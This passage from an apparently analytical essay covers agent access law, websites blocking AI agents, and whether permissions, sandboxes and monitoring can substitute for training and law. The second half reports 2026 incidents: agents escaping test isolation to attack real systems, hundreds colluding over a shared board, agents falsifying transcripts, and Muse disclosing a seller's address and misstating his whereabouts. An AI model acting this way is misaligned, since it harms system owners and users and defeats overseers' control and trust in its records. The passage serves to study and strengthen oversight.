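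Goldman cites another precedent, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). The facts are murky, but as he understands them, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and relayed some of their requests through its own internet addresses. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether, under the August reasoning, Ticketmaster would now have to sue the brokers instead, or whether Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds. He expects courts to look closely at what each provider does for its users, and he expects this to lead to inconsistent results and high legal costs.

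If websites' terms were strictly enforced against users, people would have to check them for each site before sending an assistant there, or risk a lawsuit over an ordinary errand.

### Agents that run on the operator's computers

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, two days before the court refused to reconsider. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Muse has its own browser and payment card, and that it asks before it sends an email or spends money.

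When Muse visits a shop's website, a computer that belongs to Meta sends the request. The appeal judges first asked whether Perplexity itself communicated directly with Amazon's servers. Meta appears to communicate directly with the sites Muse visits, and OpenAI would do the same whenever its machines contact a site for Dots. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid such direct connections, and Ropes & Gray warns that a different design might produce a different result.

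Meta would still have a reasonable defence. Someone who browses from a rented remote computer is normally the person visiting the websites, whoever owns the hardware. Goldman's comments mention the *Cablevision* case, in which customers pressed a button to record television programmes on the cable company's equipment. The court treated the customers as making the copies. By analogy, a user who tells Muse to buy an umbrella is the person visiting the website, using a machine that Meta supplies.

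This defence looks strongest when the user confirms a specific order. It is weaker when an agent decides by itself to look for a better phone contract, since nobody pressed a button for that visit. If a court found that Meta had accessed the site, it would have to decide whether the user's permission was enough, and *Power Ventures* suggests it isn't once the site has clearly refused.

Making so much depend on where the browser runs is odd, because the customer, the purchase and the effect on the shop may be identical either way. The distinction also favours agents that are harder to detect. An agent on a home computer uses an ordinary browser and a home internet address, so it is harder to recognise than a cloud agent, which may face more legal risk. The ruling gives no advantage to agents that identify themselves.

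### The blocks of autumn 2026

Amazon asked Meta to keep its AI assistant, Muse, off Amazon's site, and Meta refused. By 20 September, Amazon had blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shoppers who try to use Muse there see a message saying that an unauthorised agent violates terms "which our customers have agreed to" (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*).

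Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, argues that Amazon relied on its terms because it had no alternative. Muse had no user-agent name that Amazon could list in robots.txt, and Amazon could no longer use the CFAA. The second point goes too far, because the August ruling covers an assistant in the user's own browser and Muse works differently. But a site that can block an agent by technical means doesn't need to test in court whether the CFAA still applies.

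Other companies followed in October. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) carries a long extract from a report in The Verge, which covers most of the known cases:

| Site | Restriction | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No agents in customer accounts | Security | Confirmed by the bank |
| Charles Schwab | No agents in customer accounts | Security | Confirmed by the company |
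| Yelp | Only agents that pay for its data licensing programme | Commercial | Stated by the company |
| Delta Air Lines | No booking of tickets for users | None reported | Press report |
| Cars.com and Amtrak | Agents that used to work no longer do | Unknown | Users' reports |

Users have also reported that xAI's Grok, Instinct's agent and Dots can't use Amazon.

Neely suggests that some of these refusals may be the start of a negotiation, and calls Yelp's condition "a price list, not a principle". Meta has made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents. If this continues, access may depend on deals between large companies. A small developer or a person running their own agent probably can't negotiate with Walmart as Meta can, and users would then have to choose an assistant based on which shops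 it can use.

Kitson notes that people mostly use agents to research products and then decide for themselves what to buy, so Amazon's block is unlikely to affect its total sales much. Blocking agents would lose companies more sales if a large share of customers came to rely on them, and competition might then push some companies to lift their blocks without any new law. That is less likely at a company that customers can't easily leave, such as their bank or the only airline on a route.

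### Deliberate, default and accidental blocks

An agent's visit to a website can fail even if nobody decided to refuse it. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes security blocks and manual blocks from cases where a site mistakes an agent for a scraper. Neely also reports that some agents trigger systems built to stop scrapers and fraud. Sites that tighten those systems may show more "prove you are not a robot" screens to people too.

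Default settings are harder to classify. Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026), a marketing article, reports that defaults Cloudflare introduced in September are blocking shopping agents. It advises nonprofits to check their donation, membership and checkout pages. A charity whose website blocks donors' assistants by default has made no decision about agents, and it may not know that it is losing money.

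A developer can often narrow down the cause of a failed visit by repeating it under different conditions. If a person succeeds from a home connection but fails from the agent's data centre, the site is probably filtering by network address. If the person and the agent both fail only when they move quickly, the site probably limits the rate of requests. These tests don't show what the site's owner intends, but a refusal message like Amazon's does. A standard message would help operators stop sending agents where the owner doesn't want them.

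Courts should also distinguish a letter refusing access from a failed CAPTCHA. Facebook sent Power Ventures a cease-and-desist letter, and Amazon sent one to Perplexity. A CAPTCHA doesn't show whether a site accepts agents that act for its customers, so treating every failed CAPTCHA as a withdrawal of permission would let a software error determine whether access is legal.

### Phones and operating systems

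If agents are legally safer on the user's own device, the company that makes the device's operating system gains power over them. An assistant on a phone may need to respond to a spoken command, read what is on the screen and operate other apps. Google controls access to these functions on Android, where its own assistant, Gemini, competes with other companies' assistants. A rival without the same access may be unable to book a hotel even if the hotel would allow it to.

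The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. It may take measures to protect the system's integrity only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

On 27 January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do under this article for rival AI services on Android, focusing on the features Gemini uses. A parallel case concerns access to Google's search data, including for AI chatbot providers. The Act gives the Commission six months to finish such proceedings, so binding decisions were due by late July.

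Such rules can give a rival assistant the same access to the phone as Gemini, but they don't require a shop or a bank to accept its requests. Article 6(9) goes a little further by requiring gatekeepers to give users, and third parties they authorise, continuous access to the users' own data. Amazon is a gatekeeper for its marketplace, so a European customer could in principle authorise a service to collect their order history, but the article doesn't give that service the right to place an order.

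### What courts and legislators would have to decide

Courts will probably have to rule on cloud agents first. They will need to decide whether the operator, the user or both "access" a site when the operator's computer sends a request on the user's instructions. If the operator does, courts must decide whose permission counts. They will also need to decide whether a ban on agents in a site's terms binds ordinary customers, and whether an operator is liable for helping customers break it.

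Legislators could choose a middle course between guaranteeing agents access and letting websites refuse them entirely. Sites could limit agents for reasons such as security or excessive traffic, but blanket bans would be unenforceable. The proportionality test in the Digital Markets Act is one model, although a small hotel can't be expected to justify its restrictions as Google must. A law might reasonably start with banks, dominant marketplaces and public services, because customers they refuse have few alternatives.

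They would also have to decide what an agent must do in return for access. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, banks must let licensed outside companies view a customer's account or start a payment when the customer consents. Those companies must identify themselves to the bank. Agents now have an incentive to hide, because identifying themselves makes them easier to block. Under a similar rule for agents, one that signed its requests and carried a delegation credential would instead gain a right of access. The rule would also burden people who run their own agents, unless they could qualify without the licence a company would need.

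Any duty to admit agents needs a rule for who bears the losses. If an agent with valid credentials sends a customer's savings to a thief, the loss could fall on the customer, the agent's operator or the bank. If the law required the bank to admit the agent, the bank has a good case that the operator should pay, at least where the agent misread its instructions and the bank's own checks worked.

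## Can outside controls stand in for training and law?

The most ambitious claim for outside controls is that they could stop agents from making mistakes, so that rules about who pays for those mistakes would matter less. Suppose every agent had a verified identity, held only the permissions its task needed, and could act only through software that checked each request. A badly trained model could then do no more harm than its permissions allowed, and the few people it still harmed would know whom to sue. Zhu and colleagues already define a secure system on the assumption that an adversary has chosen the model. On this view, a model's character affects how useful it is but hardly affects safety, and the law is needed only for the harm that remains.

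An outsider can test a permission check by sending it forbidden requests, but no comparable test shows how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tried. A permission check can also block an action before it causes harm, while courts usually act afterward. Outside controls have these advantages, but four widely reported failures of 2026 support only part of the claim that they can stand in for training and law.

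### Four failures from 2026

At the end of May, attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to hand them other people's Instagram accounts. They briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, according to Krebs on Security (2026). 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that Meta had announced in March that its AI support could reset passwords and do other critical account maintenance. The assistant did not verify who was asking. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that attackers were still hijacking accounts a day after Meta declared the problem solved.

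This was another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the attackers used the assistant's permissions to change accounts they had no right to change themselves. The attackers said they had failed against accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out that human support staff can fall for such requests too. A compulsory identity check would probably have protected the accounts even if the attackers fooled the assistant, so this case supports outside controls.

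In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were asked to break into a fictional target and were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the test environment.

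The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered whether the system was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it decided that its target was real, although it had already broken in. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

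OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the same month, also during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Staff from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated independently. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Some others refused to take part.

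The agents had been running without many of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products. In later tests, the prompt and surrounding software used for ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made these estimates after the break-in, when it knew what to look for, so they may be generous.

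The last case involved an ordinary consumer, Matt Robb, who reviews technology in Toronto. In late September, he let Meta's Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent a message saying that Robb was there, but he was out and knew nothing about the visit.

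Robb had chosen "always allow" for Marketplace messages, but expected Muse to check again before it accepted an offer. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that the permission covered a reply template containing the address. A Meta executive said the company had found "no breach of privacy controls". Muse already had a separate permission checker that, according to SiliconANGLE, the agent can't override. The checker asks the user only if it finds no policy authorising the action, and Robb's setting presumably counted as one.

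| Incident | Identity | Permissions | Interface | Model judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's support assistant | Failed: no check on the requester | Failed: the assistant could hand over accounts | Weak: users reported no way to reach a person | Failed |
| Claude's security tests | Not the main problem | Failed: the internet connection was open | No user to ask | Failed in two models; the third stopped late |
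| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Failed: systems accepted intruders | Failed: the isolation had unknown flaws | No user to ask | Failed in about 700 agents; some others refused |
| Muse and the home address | Weak: messages came from Robb's own account | Worked as set | Failed: Robb misunderstood the setting | Failed |

Closing the internet connection would have kept Claude inside its test, and an identity check would have protected the Instagram accounts. The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with the claim, because OpenAI had tested the isolation and it still failed. In the Muse incident, the permission check worked, but the harm happened anyway.

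Unsanctioned attacks have also happened in tests run outside the two companies. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own testing. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

### When the harmful action is also the useful one

Anyone selling a keyboard for pickup eventually has to give the buyer an address. The message that led a stranger to Robb's door could have been appropriate a day later, if Robb had been home and happy with the price. A rule requiring approval before Muse sends an address would have covered this case, and Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

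That rule would not have stopped Muse from telling the buyer that Robb was there. Software that lets an agent send messages has no simple way to check whether they are true. Muse also seems to have suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum set for another item. A policy could enforce a minimum price if every offer went through a form with a price field, but it would have much less to check if the agent haggled in ordinary sentences.

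How far permissions can stand in for training depends on the agent's job. An agent that only reads one calendar and reports free dates to its owner can do little harm within its permissions, so good permissions can largely replace good training. An agent that negotiates with strangers needs permissions broad enough to allow most of the ways a negotiation can go wrong, so either someone has to approve each message or the model has to be honest and sensible.

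Even a well-trained model needs correct information about what it is allowed to do. Security tests are an extreme case, because the agent's task is to break into a computer and the only difference between success and a crime may be who owns the machine. Anthropic thinks Claude might never have gone onto the internet if its prompt had clearly listed the systems it could attack.

### Flaws in the limits themselves

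Outside controls work for any model only if the software that enforces them has no flaw the model can exploit. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a connected service. Michael and Roesner report that none of the 21 permission systems they reviewed has a proof that its enforcement is correct. Two have formal analyses of the design, but not of the code that runs. Garby and colleagues proved that their interpreter's protections hold, but such a proof doesn't cover every network setting and outside service around the interpreter.

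Any flaw in a sandbox is more dangerous when the model searches hard for a way out or when many copies of it are running. If each of 1,200 agents independently had, say, a 0.1% chance of finding and using a way out, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 70%. If better training or a better prompt made each agent a hundred times less likely to try, and therefore to succeed, that chance would fall to about 1.2%. OpenAI's agents were not independent, since one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. The same sandbox is still much safer around a model that doesn't try to get out.

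Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents on the message board had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely. A stronger sandbox would have blocked more of the cheating, but it could not have removed the models' reason to try it.

### Agents that people run themselves

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer. That person is both user and operator, and can leave out the sandbox, the AI reviewer and the agent ID. Sophos (2026), a security company, finds that open-weight models have become good enough for engineering work, while the cost of running models has fallen for both attackers and defenders. Monitoring by AI companies misses much of this. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that more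 sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched.

Training doesn't fill this gap, because someone who has an open model's files can retrain the model to stop refusing. The law applies to anyone who attacks a computer, but the police still have to find the attacker, and there may be no vendor with logs to search.

Security controls on the targeted system still work. A bank's login check doesn't depend on which model the attacker uses or who trained it. Sophos found that AI is speeding up familiar kinds of attack but found little evidence so far of entirely new ones, so established defences are still worth having. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that by 2027 AI tools would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes, so installing those fixes is more urgent.

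Private agents escape the controls an operator would install, but not those on the systems they attack. Relying on the target's controls leaves defence to the potential victims, and a small hotel is much less able to defend itself than a bank. Admitting only agents from recognised operators would not help much, because attackers could still pose as ordinary visitors. It would also shut out people who run their own agents for innocent reasons.

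### The gaps in training and law

Supporters of outside controls can reply that training and law did no better in 2026. OpenAI's agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong, but hundreds did it anyway. Better training might have changed that, but nobody outside the company could have checked beforehand whether it had worked. The victims in the Claude case could hardly have gone to court, because the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion.

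| | Training | Law | Outside controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | As the model chooses an action | Mostly after harm, though penalties can deter it | Before or during the action |
| Situations nobody foresaw | The model may judge them well or badly | Courts can decide, slowly | The software can refuse or ask someone |
| Agents that people run themselves | The owner may retrain the model | Applies if the police find the owner | Work only at the target |
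| Who can check it | Mainly the developer | Courts and the public | Testers with access to the system |

The hacking law in *Amazon v. Perplexity* punishes intentional access, so it is a poor fit for a company that believed its test machines were offline. A negligence claim seems more suitable, because it depends on whether the company took reasonable care. But no court order can make the buyer forget where Robb lives. An enforced approval step could have kept the address private.

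This is a good reason to have outside controls, but not to rely on them alone. They work best where the forbidden action is easy to define, such as changing an account without proof of ownership. Training is needed more where the right action depends on circumstances the software can't detect, and law is needed more where a company has no reason of its own to protect the person at risk.

### Incentives and records

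Meta could have demanded proof of ownership before its assistant changed an account. Stricter checks cost a platform money and frustrate honest users who have lost access, while the owner of a stolen account bears much of the loss. Suppose a control costs C and prevents expected losses of L, of which the company would bear a share s. The company gains from installing the control only if

C < sL,

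although everyone together gains whenever C < L. Liability raises s. Without it, companies will leave out some worthwhile controls, however well engineers design them. Bad publicity also raises s, and may be why Meta is improving its permission prompt, but most people whose agents make a mistake don't have a large online audience as Robb does.

The law in turn depends on records that only technical systems can keep. Anthropic found the three break-ins because it had stored the transcripts of its tests, and it began looking because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. A legal duty to keep such records and report serious incidents would make such discoveries depend less on each company's goodwill.

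The agent must also be unable to alter the records, because a court or an insurer would have good reason to doubt a log that the agent could have changed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The software that carries out the actions should therefore write the log, and a separate system should store it.

Companies still give outside investigators access voluntarily. The METR and Redwood researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent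 researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which logs of tool calls cannot replace.

Developers can use the same records for training. OpenAI is building exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original permissions, both of which its agents failed to do in July.

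### Measuring what each layer adds

News reports can't show which layer prevents the most harm, because a failure usually makes the news only after every control has missed it. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, explains why the Claude case counts as an incident. Such collections help researchers find patterns, but they don't show how many harmful actions the controls stopped.

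If agents attempt a harmful actions, and layer j misses a share mⱼ of those that reach it, the number that cause harm is

a × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ.

Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions. Permission checks stop 900, an AI reviewer stops 80 of the remaining 100, and 20 cause harm. Without the reviewer, 100 would have caused harm, and without the permission checks, 200 would have if the reviewer still missed one in five. But the reviewer might do better or worse on the actions that the permission checks normally stop, so finding the actual number would require a test with those checks switched off.

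To estimate these rates, companies would have to report near misses as well as harm, including:

- how many actions of the same kind the agents took, and how many harmful ones each control stopped
- which controls were switched on, and what each decided
- what the user or operator had told the agent, and what they believed they had allowed
- who noticed the harm, how long that took, and whether the victim received a remedy

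Researchers could then replay the recorded actions through controls that were missing at the time, as OpenAI did with its AI reviewer. They could estimate the effect of training by giving different models the same tasks and permissions and comparing the results. Independent teams should classify the causes, because a company may prefer to blame a setting rather than its model, or a user's choice rather than its interface.

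The effect of law is harder to isolate, but the EU's delayed oversight duties could help researchers measure it. From December 2027, the duties will apply to agents that screen job applicants but normally not to those that book hotels. If researchers start recording incidents in both groups now, they can see whether harm falls faster among the recruitment agents once the duties apply. They would need to allow for other differences between the two markets, and for the extra incidents that recruitment companies may report because the law requires them to look for problems.
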